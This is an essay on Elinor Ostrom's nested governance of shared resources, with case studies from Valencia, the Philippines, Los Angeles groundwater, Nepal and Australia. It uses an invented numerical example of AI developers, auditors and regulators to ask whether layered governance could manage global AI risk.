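# Nested governance of shared resources and whether it can work for global AI risk

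## Commons, layers of governance and the problem of scale

Nested governance organizes authority in layers, with smaller bodies keeping real powers of their own inside larger ones. The idea comes from research on shared natural resources. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) compared communities that had kept mountain pastures, forests and irrigation canals productive for generations. In the larger and more complex cases, small groups of users operated inside bigger groups, an arrangement Ostrom called "nested enterprises".

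Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether such layering also works for global dangers. The innermost layer is the safety teams inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The outer layers are industry bodies, then state, national and European regulators, and finally a few international institutions. This arrangement structurally resembles one of Ostrom's nested systems, but she studied resources whose misuse hurt mainly the people who used them, while a serious failure at one AI developer could hurt people who have never dealt with it. We therefore need to know why layers worked in the small cases and which of those reasons also apply to AI.

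### Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's reply

*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) defines a common-pool resource, or commons, as a resource that is difficult to keep people out of and where one person's use leaves less for others. Fishing grounds, groundwater basins and irrigation canals are examples. A weather forecast is not a commons, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Users of a commons therefore have an incentive to free-ride, both by taking too much and by contributing too little to upkeep that will benefit them anyway.

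In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* that herders will ruin a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets the whole gain from it but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals. Elinor Ostrom presents the argument as a game between two herders on a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. If each grazes half that number, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they like, both earn nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore earns more by overgrazing, whatever the other does (11 rather than 10, or 0 rather than −1), so both overgraze.

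Hardin saw two ways out, state control and private ownership. In the game, state control works if an agency fines every overgrazer 2 units, because the temptation payoff drops from 11 to 9 and restraint pays more. Ostrom objected that this assumes an agency that knows how much the meadow can bear, watches everyone and costs nothing to run. Suppose instead that the agency fines an overgrazer with probability *p* and wrongly fines a restrained herder with probability *q*. Restraint then pays more only if 10 − 2*q* is greater than 11 − 2*p*, so *p* must exceed *q* by more than one half. If the agency catches 70% of overgrazers but wrongly fines 30% of restrained herders, overgrazing still pays more.

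Ostrom's larger reply to Hardin was that real users of a commons can often talk to each other and change the rules, which the players in his game cannot do. Many had done so for centuries without a state to enforce the rules from day to day and without dividing the resource into private lots. Ostrom and colleagues compare the grasslands of northern Asia across three countries. In Mongolia, which let herders keep their traditional group ownership and seasonal movements, about a tenth of the pasture had degraded. In the Russian part, where the state had imposed collectives with permanent settlements, about three-quarters had degraded. In China, which had tried collectives and later individual allotments, the figure was more than a third. The three countries differ in much besides their property rules, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that only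 the state or the market can protect a pasture.

The evidence that small groups can govern their own commons has grown since Ostrom's study. Cole, Epstein and McGinnis call it irrefutable, but add that success depends on how well the institutions fit their surroundings. The evidence is narrower than its fame suggests. Ostrom studied only renewable resources, each within one country and each heavily relied on by 50 to 15,000 people. She chose cases that showed the process clearly and did not claim they were a random sample. She also excluded every situation in which users could do major harm to outsiders, which ruled out nearly all one-way pollution. Of these limits, the last makes it hardest to apply her findings to AI.

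### The eight design principles

The rules themselves varied so much from place to place that Ostrom could not explain success by any particular rule. She looked for what the successful arrangements had in common at a more general level and found eight principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. Rules about taking from the resource suit local conditions and match what users must put in.
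3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors either are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and depend on how serious the offence is and on its context.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance takes the form of nested enterprises.

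The eighth principle names six activities: appropriation (taking from the resource), provision (building and maintaining it), monitoring, enforcement, conflict resolution and governance. In the larger cases, all six "are organized in multiple layers of nested enterprises". Ostrom's reason was that farmers on a small side canal face different problems from the larger group on the canal that feeds it, and the main works that divert the river pose different problems again. A system with rules at one level but not the others is incomplete and may not last.

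The first seven principles support one another. A user can safely obey the rules as long as most others do too, and monitoring shows whether they do. Mild first penalties bring first-time offenders back into compliance and reassure everyone else that someone is checking. The system depends on a conditional promise, "I will if you will", which is safe to make only where cheating is detected. The seventh principle protects the arrangement from interference by higher governments. Preemption, in which a higher government overrides or forbids the rules of a lower one, is the clearest violation of that principle.

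Ostrom called the list speculative and would not call any item on it necessary. The eighth principle has the least support because it rests only on her larger cases, the irrigation federations in Spain and the Philippines, with groundwater management around Los Angeles as a related example. Twelve years later, *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), a volume from the US National Research Council, still found surprisingly little research on institutions that link levels of governance.

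### How layers grow

The case for layers starts with the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group will often fail to act on a shared interest because each can enjoy the result without contributing. He proposed reorganizing the large group as a small group of small groups, each small enough for its members to trust one another. Marshall (2008), in *Nesting, subsidiarity, and community-based environmental governance beyond the local level*, points out that reorganizing is itself a collective task, and that Olson did not explain how a group too big to cooperate on anything else would manage it.

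In Marshall's account, Ostrom filled the gap by observing that a large problem can often be split into parts, some of them small enough for people who already trust each other to solve on their own. Take a valley where a thousand farmers share a silted canal system and cannot reach agreement. The fifteen who share one ditch are neighbours, and they can clear it in a weekend. Once several ditches have working groups, the next problem, how to share the branch canal, involves a handful of groups rather than hundreds of strangers. Each group can send someone to speak for it and can hold its own members to a bargain. Ostrom adds that building a larger body on existing groups takes far fewer resources than starting with no base. The process can repeat, and some of the irrigation systems she studied had three or four layers.

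Here, a level is a position on a scale of size, from team to firm to nation to world. A unit is one body at a given level, such as a canal group, a power company or an AI developer.

Lower units must trust a new layer of governance as well as one another. Marshall notes that a higher body helps them rely on one another only to the extent that they trust it not to fail them. If the valley council promises to punish water thieves but ignores theft by a councillor's cousin, the ditch groups are worse off than before, because they have relaxed their own guard. People tend to trust units that they created and whose rules they can still change, which is a practical reason to keep the small groups active inside the large one. Keeping them active also makes a nested system polycentric, meaning that it has several centres of decision that are partly independent of one another. A ministry with regional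 offices also has layers, but it is not nested in Ostrom's sense because the offices carry out orders.

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes the Maine lobster fishery as such a system. The fishermen of each harbour form a "harbor gang" that decides who may set traps in its waters, while state law sets size limits and protects egg-bearing females. In the late 1920s stocks were very low and many harbours had trouble enforcing the rules. The state intervened, partly by threatening to close the fishery, and by the late 1930s stocks had recovered. When the harbour system later began to break down, the state divided the coast into zones with elected councils, which almost at once set up an informal council of councils for problems bigger than any one zone. About six patrol officers on the water were enough to police 6,800 lobstermen because the gangs do most of the policing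 themselves. They do so because the lobsters they protect are largely the ones they will catch.

### Which task belongs at which level

Subsidiarity is the rule that a task belongs at the lowest level able to do it properly. It comes from the moral idea that social groupings exist to serve the individual, and the European Union has adopted it as a constitutional principle. It is also notoriously open to interpretation. Marshall cites a remark by Mary Robinson, later the UN's human rights chief, that its main advantage seems to be that it can mean anything to anyone.

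Margaret McKean, who had studied Japanese village commons, stated the subsidiarity principle more precisely in 2002, as Marshall reports. In her version, a unit is free to handle any task that affects nobody in another unit. A task with spillovers, meaning effects on people outside the unit, moves up until it reaches a level that adequately represents everyone with a real interest in it.

Marshall agrees with this but thinks it leaves out capacity. A small group may be able to judge its own disputes without harming outsiders, yet lack the money or skill to do it well, or find that doing so divides the group. Some tasks should therefore move to a higher level than spillovers alone require, but no higher than necessary. He adds that higher levels have a duty to help lower ones build the capacity they lack, and that governments habitually underestimate what small units can organize for themselves.

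When one unit's conduct can affect everyone, McKean's rule, read literally, requires a decision at the global level. A developer may choose its own office hours, but the decision whether to train or release a system that could cause a global catastrophe belongs at a level that represents everyone it might harm. No existing body has both that membership and the power to decide. The result is a scale mismatch, in which a unit can cause harm beyond the authority of the body that governs it. Even an association of every developer would not fix this, because McKean's test is whether the affected people are represented, and most of them are not developers.

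The rule still leaves work for the lower levels. Setting a limit on acceptable risk is a separate task from testing whether a particular system exceeds it, and the people best able to do the testing may all work inside the company that built the system. Marshall used capacity as a reason to move tasks up, but here it is a reason to keep testing at the lower levels. A workable division might set the limit at the top and leave most of the testing to the bottom, with someone in between to check the tests. This would still be nested governance, but a more demanding kind, because the lower units would hold the information on which everyone's safety depends and have their own reasons to slant it.

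Small commons have occasionally faced a similar problem, though in most of them the harm from each violation simply adds up. One extra cow does little damage, and the group can tolerate a fair amount of cheating. Ostrom retells McKean's account of the Japanese village of Yamanaka in the depression of the 1930s, when nearly everyone stole wood from the common forest and nearly everyone knew it, but the commons survived because people took only what they desperately needed. In the village of Shiwa, by contrast, a broken dike during a severe drought could have done so much damage to others that even one violation was too many. The guards themselves had reason to cheat, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over.

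Shiwa faced a weakest-link risk, where a single unit's failure is enough to harm everyone. The village managed that risk, which shows that self-governing groups can reach full compliance when they must. Everyone watched everyone else, in one place and for a limited time.

### Five questions for any layered system

*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) lists six features that local commons of the kind Ostrom studied tend to share, and other systems can be checked against each one. Local commons are local or regional in extent. Their users number from tens to a few thousand. People deplete the resource knowingly, because their purpose is to take from it. The costs of overuse fall within the group that gains from it. The users share a culture and institutions. Finally, they can learn from experience, because the resource recovers within human memory and its behavior stays much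 the same. According to Stern, global commons lack all six features, and he extends the analysis to the risks of emerging technologies.

For a system of nested layers the six features reduce to four questions, and Ostrom's eighth principle supplies a fifth.

1. *Does a unit's failure stay inside it?* In a local commons it mostly does, which is why outsiders can afford to leave the users alone. Where units can push their costs onto others, Stern warns, giving them more autonomy may make matters worse.

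2. *Do the rule-makers bear the loss?* Farmers who write a bad rotation rule go short of water themselves. A board that writes a lax safety rule may collect the profit while strangers carry most of the risk. Partial exposure counts for something here, since a company that fears for its reputation or its licence bears some of the loss.

3. *Do the rules reach every relevant unit?* Coverage is the share of the units able to cause the harm that a layer of governance actually reaches. On a canal, geography settles the matter, because anyone who takes water has to be on the canal. A technology that spreads has no such edge, and the units outside the rules may be the very ones that chose to stay out.

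4. *Can the group learn from failure?* Ostrom's users found their rules by trial and error, with some dams washing out after the first heavy rains. That requires failures that are visible, survivable and similar enough to the next one to teach something. Near misses can serve where disasters cannot, provided that people report them.

5. *Do higher layers build on lower ones, and can they act when those fail?* These are separate abilities. A federation may rest on strong local groups and still have no means of overruling a bad one, while a distant agency may have sweeping powers and no information. Maine had both halves. A shared culture helps, since it makes trust between levels cheaper.

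A system can do well on some of these questions and badly on others, and its strengths don't necessarily offset its weaknesses. If one failure is enough for catastrophe, poor coverage can undo good answers to all the other questions. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be.

### Five developers: an invented example

In this example, five AI developers work independently, and each has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given period. The numbers are invented, and only the relations between them matter.

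The chance that all five fail is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. This figure matters if the five are fisheries, each with its own rules and its own stock of fish. A single authority that imposes one mistaken rule on all five can lose them all at once, which is why Ostrom favoured many parallel experiments over one central plan. Ostrom and colleagues argue that parallel regimes do not make an error less likely for any one resource, but greatly reduce the chance of disaster for all the resources in a region.

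For a weakest-link risk, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the five developers fails, which is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The independence that protected the region's fisheries gives no protection here, and each additional developer raises the chance of a failure, which reaches 65% with ten.

The example can also include two outside layers, an industry auditor and a government regulator. Each misses 30% of failures and stops the rest in time. If they work independently, both miss a failure with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Each developer's chance of an unstopped failure then falls from 10% to 0.9%, and the chance that at least one of the five developers has an unstopped failure falls to 4.4%.

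| Arrangement | Chance of at least one unstopped failure |
|---|---|
| No outside layers | 41% |
| Auditor and regulator, working independently | 4.4% |
| The same, but one developer escapes both | 13.2% |
| The same, but the regulator sees only what the auditor reports | 14.1% |

Imperfect layers can therefore greatly reduce risk, as long as they cover every developer and do not depend on each other. If one of the five developers escapes both layers, the risk triples to 13.2%. Even perfect supervision of the other four could not bring it below 10%, because the uncovered developer alone contributes that much. If the regulator learns only what the auditor chooses to report, it catches nothing that the auditor missed, and the risk is 14.1%, the same as with the auditor alone.

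These figures assume that developers fail independently, but real developers' failures are correlated because they use similar methods, hire from the same pool of people and face the same commercial pressure. If each developer's risk stays at 10%, this correlation raises the chance that all five fail and lowers the chance that at least one does. In the extreme case, where they all fail together or not at all, both chances are 10%. Correlation between the outside layers only increases the risk. The example also assumes that a layer stops every failure it detects, though auditors and regulators may lack the power to do so. Finally, it gives the developer outside the rules the same 10% risk as the others, although a company that avoids oversight may well be riskier.

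The assumption most open to dispute is that nobody can contain a catastrophe once it has started. Ostrom did not assume this about commons. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, she argued that one strength of polycentric systems is that larger units can step in when small ones fail, and vice versa. The same would be true of AI if governments or rival developers could shut down or outmatch a dangerous system after its release. If they contained half of all failures, the 41% would drop to 23% and the 4.4% to 2.2%. They could do so only if they learned of the failure in time and could act without the consent of the company that caused it.

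## Irrigation in Spain and the Philippines and groundwater in Los Angeles

Ostrom's eighth principle draws on irrigation canals in the *huertas* of eastern Spain, irrigated plains around towns such as Valencia and Murcia, and on the land of the *zanjeras*, farmers' irrigation societies in the northern Philippines. The Los Angeles groundwater case is more recent and better documented, and it shows how people caught in a race to use up a resource built layers of governance.

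### Who decides what on a canal

Eighty-four farmers served by two of Valencia's canals met in a monastery on 29 May 1435 to put their rules in writing. They settled who had rights to the water, how to share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals and what offenders would pay. By the time Ostrom described them, Valencia's farmers had been revising such rules and electing their own officials for at least 550 years.

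The river Turia feeds Valencia's main canals. In an ordinary dry season, water passes along each side canal in a fixed order. When their turn comes, farmers take as much as they judge their crops need, provided they waste none. Anyone who is not ready waits for the next round.

The farmers on each main canal form a community and elect its chief executive, the syndic, who must own and farm land on that canal. The syndic employs the guards, levies fines and rules on day-to-day disputes, while an elected committee decides when to close the canal for maintenance. In an extreme drought, some decisions move from the farmers up to the syndic, who limits how long each farmer may draw water according to the state of the crops.

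The syndics of seven canals form the next layer. Every Thursday they sit as a water court outside the cathedral, hear disputes in public without lawyers and decide at once. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the ruling. Afterwards they may meet as a committee to decide when the canals should switch to low-water rules, a choice that no canal could sensibly make alone. In Murcia, which has about 30 canal communities, the court's members are chosen by a monthly lottery among the communities' officials.

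Much of the monitoring takes no extra effort, because a farmer waiting for water stands beside the canal and can see whether the farmer ahead is taking too long. Records from Castellón, a similar huerta nearby, list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, most of them for a few pennies. Ostrom estimates that farmers there had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water, against roughly 200 recorded thefts. Even if the guards missed three out of four thefts, farmers would still have passed up about 97% of those chances.

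### Nine societies and one dam

The zanjeras divide the work differently because their hardest problem is labour. Nine of them share a 100-metre brush dam across the Bacarra-Vintar River on the island of Luzon. The river destroys the dam every rainy season, in some years three or four times. In 1980 the nine societies had 431 shareholders in total, with between 20 and 73 members each.

Each zanjera elects its own officers, runs its own finances and maintains its own smaller canals. The heads of the nine zanjeras make up the federation's board, which decides when to rebuild the dam. The five largest zanjeras each send a work team, and the four smallest combine to form two more. The board then divides the dam into seven sections according to the size of the teams and the difficulty of the riverbed, so that each team can see the others' progress. In 1980, working members gave an average of about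 39 unpaid days to their own zanjera and the federation combined, and attendance was about 94%.

The layout of the land supports these rules. In many zanjeras every member farms one plot near the head of the canal and others further down, so nobody gains by depriving the lower end of water. The officers receive extra plots at the tail as compensation for their work, which gives them a personal reason to get water that far. When water is short, the upstream societies let the whole flow pass for several nights, and the downstream ones send people up to guard the gates.

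The water could be used more efficiently. Robert Siy, whose fieldwork Ostrom draws on, found that dividing it differently would raise harvests downstream without lowering them upstream. But each society's share of the water roughly matches its share of the work, so the societies would also have had to renegotiate the labour, and some might not have been able to supply more. When Siy asked members about their main irrigation problems, none complained that the division was unfair.

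The dam also helps show why Ostrom thought that rules at only one level were incomplete. The fields could go dry if either level lacked rules. If the only rules were those inside each zanjera, nobody could have summoned seven teams or told them which section to build. The federation's board of nine, without zanjera rules to rely on, would have had to chase every absent worker and settle every quarrel over a ditch.

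Higher layers brought their own danger, because a structure that serves everyone is more worth seizing than a small ditch usually is. At Alicante, south of Valencia, farmers took the lead in building the large Tibi Dam in 1594. The Crown took it over in 1739 and kept it for a century. After the Crown returned it, the farmers waited another 25 years for the right to choose the officers who ran the system.

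### A race to pump

The groundwater around Los Angeles lies in beds of sand and gravel that rain and rivers refill. The safe yield of such a basin is the amount that users can take each year without drawing it down in the long run. If they exceed it for long enough, the gravel may compact and hold less water, and seawater may seep in near the coast. Ostrom put the cost of replacing the storage in one of these basins at about $3 billion.

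California law made it risky for water users to pump less. Landowners above a basin could pump water for use on their own land, and in a shortage they shared the cuts among themselves. Cities and water companies that pumped for use elsewhere had a claim only to the surplus, with older users ahead of newer ones. But anyone who openly took more than the surplus for over five years could acquire a right that outranked the landowners'. A company's pumping could therefore give it the strongest claim in the basin or one of the weakest, depending on whether a court later decided that there had been a surplus.

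Nobody knew whether the basin had surplus water, because nobody had measured its supply or everyone's withdrawals. A landowner who sued while the basin still had water to spare would lose, but one who sued too late might find that the right to the water had already passed to someone else. Lawyers told their clients to pump what they needed and defend their pumping afterwards.

The physics of the basin also encouraged pumping. As the water level fell, everyone had to lift water farther, but each pumper paid only part of the extra cost that his own pumping caused. A pumper who left water in the ground could not count on having it later, because a rival could take it. Even pumpers who foresaw the ruin of the basin therefore had good reason to keep pumping, and they did so for decades.

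### Three settlements

The solution began in the Raymond Basin, which is inland and covers 40 square miles. The city of Pasadena pumped about half of the basin's water. For some years it had refilled the basin with floodwater at its own expense, which also benefited neighbours who paid nothing. Pasadena then tried to negotiate a general cut in pumping, failed, and in 1937 sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers.

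The court asked a state agency, the Division of Water Resources, to measure the basin. The draft report took until 1943 and cost about $53,000, and it gave all the parties the same figures for the first time. It found that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot) from a basin with a safe yield of 21,900.

The lawsuit also meant that if they failed to agree, a judge would decide whose rights counted. Before it, failure had meant more pumping. Ostrom illustrates the choice with rounded numbers. Suppose the landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet and the cities and companies 18,000, and the total must fall to 22,000. If the judge finds there was a surplus, the landowners may keep their 12,000 and the others drop to 10,000. If the judge finds no surplus, the others may keep their 18,000 and the landowners drop to 4,000. An equal percentage cut leaves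 about 8,800 and 13,200, so each side avoids its worst outcome and a long trial.

Thirty of the 32 parties signed an agreement on those lines within six months, and one more signed later. On 23 December 1944 the judge made the agreement binding on all 32, including the company that still refused. The judge also appointed the Division of Water Resources as watermaster, the official monitor who records what each party pumps. Parties could lease or sell their shares, which helped those hurt most by the cut.

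West Basin, on the coast, was harder. The lawsuit there involved about 500 parties, none of them dominant, although 19 producers took about 85% of the water. Producers near the sea stood to lose their wells long before those inland. Many believed the salt in coastal wells was a local problem until a 1944 study that nine coastal cities arranged with federal and county agencies found that seawater had entered all along the shore. The producers formed an association that year or soon after, and three of them went to court in October 1945.

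The state then found that the safe yield was 30,000 acre-feet, while pumpers were taking 90,000 by 1952. Nobody would accept a two-thirds cut. A committee of the association asked its engineers how much users could give up without serious economic harm, and they answered 25% to 30%. The committee wrote a contract that would bind its signatories only once the holders of 80% of the rights had signed and the court had approved it, so nobody risked being the only one to cut back. By November 1954 the signatories held 82.5% of the rights, and the court put the agreement into effect.

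Hawthorne, an inland city, stayed out of the agreement. By 1960 it was pumping at least 2,250 acre-feet a year more than the agreement would have allowed, and water levels under the city kept falling while they rose nearly everywhere else. Its neighbours sent envoys and gave its mayor a seat on the association's executive committee, but could not persuade the city to join. The final judgment of August 1961 divided 64,065 acre-feet among 99 parties and bound Hawthorne too. The city appealed, lost, and then complied.

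Central Basin, with about 750 well owners in the 1950s, had the advantage of going last. Its association hired a private engineering firm instead of waiting for a state referee, left out the smallest pumpers and worked out most of the terms before suing in 1962. Within ten months the holders of 79% of the rights had agreed to cut pumping by 20%. A judge approved the final settlement in October 1965. The process cost about $450,000, compared with an estimated $3 million in West Basin.

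Compliance was high in all three basins. Each year every party received a list of how much every other party had pumped. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its share in West Basin for a couple of years, the watermaster devoted several pages of the annual report to the company, and it soon complied. The watermaster preferred to stay neutral and leave lawsuits to the parties, who had a stronger interest in bringing them.

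### A new layer and what the state supplied

Even after the settlements, West Basin's users were entitled to about twice its safe yield, so the basin still needed replenishing. Once those users pumped less, water that would normally have flowed in from Central Basin began to flow the other way, towards neighbours who had not yet cut back. Neither basin could solve this alone, and no existing agency had both the right boundaries and the right powers.

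The water producers and other interested agencies therefore drafted a state law, passed in 1955, that allowed southern Californians to create districts for refilling groundwater. In November 1959 voters approved a single district for West and Central Basins by about four to one. The district taxes pumping and uses the money to buy water, some of which it injects into a line of wells along the coast to keep seawater out of the groundwater. It kept a tiny staff and contracted the work to the county. When its main supplier raised the price of water in 1966, it found a second source, treated wastewater.

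The joint district added a new layer to the existing ones. West Basin's producers feared that the larger Central Basin would outvote them and accepted the district only after receiving assurances about the coastal barrier and their representation. The private associations kept operating, and their engineers questioned the district's officials at regular meetings. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom recalled that the same people facing the same shortage behaved quite differently in their association, in the courtroom and before the legislature. Each setting served a different purpose, much as the layers of governance on a canal do.

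The pumpers supplied the terms of the settlements and most of the money. They had no power to bind anyone who refused to agree. The associations could plead with Hawthorne, but only a court could order it to stop. The state also provided measurements that rival parties would accept, an official monitor, about a third of the monitoring costs and the legal authority to tax every well. Its unclear water law had helped cause the problem by making pumping so urgent.

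Pasadena had also helped to found the Metropolitan Water District, which brought water from the Colorado River, and users who pumped less could increasingly buy from it. Without this replacement, a cut of a quarter or more would have been much harder to accept.

Similar legal tools achieved far less in the Mojave Desert, northeast of the city. The region had 15 groundwater basins, some connected and others not. The Mojave Water Agency, created in 1960, went to court in 1966 to settle water rights for the whole region at once, as if it were a single basin. Users had no voluntary associations in which to discuss whether they shared a problem. Large pumpers clashed with small ones, and farmers with industry, and the agency suspended its case in 1974. When Ostrom wrote in 1990, nobody had found a way to limit pumping there. The Mojave was larger and more divided than the coastal basins, so the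 lack of local associations does not fully explain the failure. Still, the effort began at the top, with a special district and a court case, and neither could replace agreement among local users.

### How well the eighth principle has held up

A few well-chosen cases can suggest a principle but not test it. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) carried out the broadest test in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They reviewed 91 studies and coded 77 cases from them. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all, and recorded whether each principle was present in a case and whether the users had managed their resource successfully. A case counted in favour of a principle if the principle and success were both present or both absent, and against it otherwise.

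| Principle | Cases for | Cases against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 | 11.7 |
| Benefits match contributions | 20 | 2 | 10.0 |
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 53 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Monitors are present | 50 | 13 | 3.8 |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Users can help change the rules | 36 | 13 | 2.8 |
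| Penalties start small | 25 | 11 | 2.3 |
| Clear limits of the resource itself | 29 | 13 | 2.2 |
| Governments respect users' right to organize | 35 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Nested enterprises | 34 | 17 | 2.0 |

Nesting came last and was the only principle that missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If nesting made no difference, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in fifteen. Still, 27 of the 40 nested cases succeeded (68%), compared with 4 of the 11 that were not nested (36%). But eleven cases are very few, and success may lead to nesting, since groups that succeed also last long enough to form federations. An earlier version of the review, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), covered 112 studies and also gave nesting the lowest ratio of supporting to opposing cases, 34 to 16. The two reviews overlap too much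 to count as separate evidence.

Testing the principles one at a time may miss their combined effects. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases to look for combinations. Their stricter definition of success required both an undamaged resource and an absence of conflict and distrust among its users. Successful cases had on average 8.7 of the eleven principles, and failures had 4.3. Two principles, rules that suited local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions, mattered for irrigation, fisheries and forests alike. Nesting was not one of them. However, only 27 cases had complete information, and 16 had none on nesting.

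Most of the resources in these samples are small, such as a village forest or an inshore fishery. A single community with a single forest has little need for nesting, so nesting may have scored poorly partly because of which cases researchers studied. But for the same reason, the samples provide no statistical support for nesting in large systems, where it should matter most. Cox and colleagues did not formally test large systems and left open whether the principles apply to them.

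### Canals and basins against the five questions

In both cases the damage stayed within a limited area. Theft or neglect on a canal mostly hurts the farmers who depend on it. The boundaries of a groundwater basin are harder to see, but engineers could map them, and when West and Central Basins turned out to affect each other, their users could extend the district to cover both.

The people who made the rules mostly suffered when the rules were bad, though not equally. A syndic in Valencia farms on the canal, and a zanjera's officers depend on its driest plots. This was less true in Alicante, where only owners of at least 1.8 hectares could vote in the general assembly, while 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. In West Basin, inland pumpers such as Hawthorne were least threatened by seawater intrusion.

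On the canals, the rules easily covered everyone who used the water, because a farmer without access to a canal cannot take water from it. Around Los Angeles, most of the large pumpers joined a voluntary agreement, but it took a court judgment to bind those who refused and further lawsuits to stop newcomers who began to pump without buying rights.

Both groups could also learn from failures they survived. Engineers on the Bacarra-Vintar River got new practice every year. The pumpers had decades of warning from falling water levels and salty wells, and those in Central Basin learned from West Basin's mistakes.

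These systems differed most in what a higher layer could do when a lower one failed. The zanjera federation relied on each member to send its team and left members' internal affairs to them. The Los Angeles pumpers had the backing of California's courts. A group of users that cannot count on its members' goodwill probably needs similar backing.

The pumping race is the closest of these cases to a race between AI developers. A pumper who held back lost water to rivals and perhaps a legal right as well, much as a developer that delays a powerful system may lose customers and staff to a competitor that does not. In both cases restraint makes sense mainly if the others accept it too, so West Basin's contract is an attractive model because it became binding only once enough users had signed.

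The consequences of failure are less similar for groundwater and AI. At worst, the pumpers would have ruined a basin over many years, and the region could have imported water to make up the loss. A partial solution was therefore tolerable. An agreement covering 82.5% of West Basin's rights raised water levels almost at once, even though the city of Hawthorne was still pumping freely, and the users had seven more years to bring the city in. If a single developer outside the rules could cause a global catastrophe, an agreement with the same coverage might leave most of the danger in place.

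## Layers added from above in Nepal and Australia

The farmers of Valencia and the water producers of Los Angeles built their upper layers themselves, with help from courts and legislatures. In Nepal and Australia, governments led this work. Nepal's irrigation department replaced farmers' organizations with its own, and Australia's governments placed much larger bodies over existing local groups.

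### Concrete canals and mud dams

Farmer-managed canals contribute about three times as much to Nepal's irrigated agriculture as government-managed ones. The farmers divert rivers with mud, stone and trees, while the government uses concrete and steel to build headworks, the structures that direct river water into a canal. Ostrom and colleagues report that farmers grow fewer crops on the government systems, even though those systems should deliver more water.

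| Crop intensity | 97 farmer-owned systems | 21 government-owned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Head end of the canal | 246% | 208% |
| Tail end of the canal | 237% | 182% |
| Gap between head and tail | 9 points | 26 points |

Crop intensity measures how much of the land farmers use over a year. It is 100% if they plant all of it for one season, or half of it for two, and 300% if they plant all of it for three. A hectare at the tail of a government canal therefore grows about half a crop less each year than one at the tail of a farmers' canal. The gap between head and tail shows how evenly the water is shared, because farmers at the head can always take water first.

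The political scientist Wai Fung Lam, whose research supplied these figures, also ran a regression that controlled for the size of the system, the slope of the land, differences in farmers' incomes and other sources of water. Government ownership and modern headworks were each still associated with less water at the tail. A plausible reason for the headworks result is that a mud dam needs everyone's labour after each flood, so farmers at the head have to keep those at the tail willing to come, while a concrete dam removes that need.

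The comparison is limited because it covers only twenty-one government systems, and officials may have built them in places where farmers had already struggled. The river also matters a great deal. Regmi (2008), in *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, found that farmers' systems in the Chitwan district performed better on gentle, steady rivers than on steep, seasonal ones, even though farmers on the difficult rivers followed their rules more closely. A high harvest therefore does not prove good governance. But Lam also compared behaviour directly, and found that farmers followed the rules more and trusted one another nearly twice as much in the systems they ran themselves.

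### What Chiregad lost

The Chiregad project in Dang, funded by the US Agency for International Development, shows how a government can waste an existing organization. Five farmer-run systems had irrigated the area and supplied all five villages with adequate water. The irrigation department put in permanent headworks and cement-lined canals. Its designers did not study how the farmers shared water, and the department appointed a user committee that included none of the systems' water managers.

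Ostrom and colleagues report that the new system never consistently supplied more than two of the villages, while Regmi puts the number at three. Both rely on the same researcher, R. M. Hilton, and by either figure at least two villages lost a reliable supply. Farm output fell below its earlier level, the new committee did not function, and the old associations weakened.

Regmi traces such failures to the position of officials, who run canals with little money and few staff and have little reason to build long relationships with farmers. They therefore tend to set one simple rule for sharing water across the whole system, and often neglect to enforce it. Farmers with different crops need water at different times, so they break the rule, which leads to quarrels and breached canals. Returning a canal to its users does not reverse these problems. When Nepal's government later encouraged such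 transfers, farmers who doubted they would last did not want to put time into them.

Berkes (2002), in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, recounts that Nepal's government nationalized the country's forests in 1957 to slow deforestation. This took power away from the village institutions that had shared out the forests, and in practice left the forests open to anyone.

Outside help can also strengthen local groups. In Sri Lanka's Gal Oya district, a programme that began in 1979 revived the country's largest and reputedly most run-down irrigation system. Marshall cites it as an example of handing over easy tasks first, where local ability was clear or failure would do little harm. Each small success gave the farmers confidence to attempt a larger one, and they eventually won the government's respect. In Nepal's Indrawati basin, a project on 19 farmer-managed systems aimed to improve both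 the canals and the farmers' ability to organize, according to SES Library, an online collection of case studies. The International Water Management Institute's *Driving sustainable irrigation through farmer empowerment in Nepal* (2013) credits the institute's strategy with keeping a system in central Nepal going over the long term. The institute was judging its own work, but the government did tell other international organizations to follow the same strategy.

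### Australia's regions

Australia began with small groups. In 1989 the federal government launched the Landcare programme, which spent A$340 million over a decade to help farmers repair degraded land together. A typical group had 20 to 30 members, and by 1997 there were about 4,270 groups. State governments meanwhile set up committees for whole river catchments and relied on the landcare groups to carry out their plans voluntarily.

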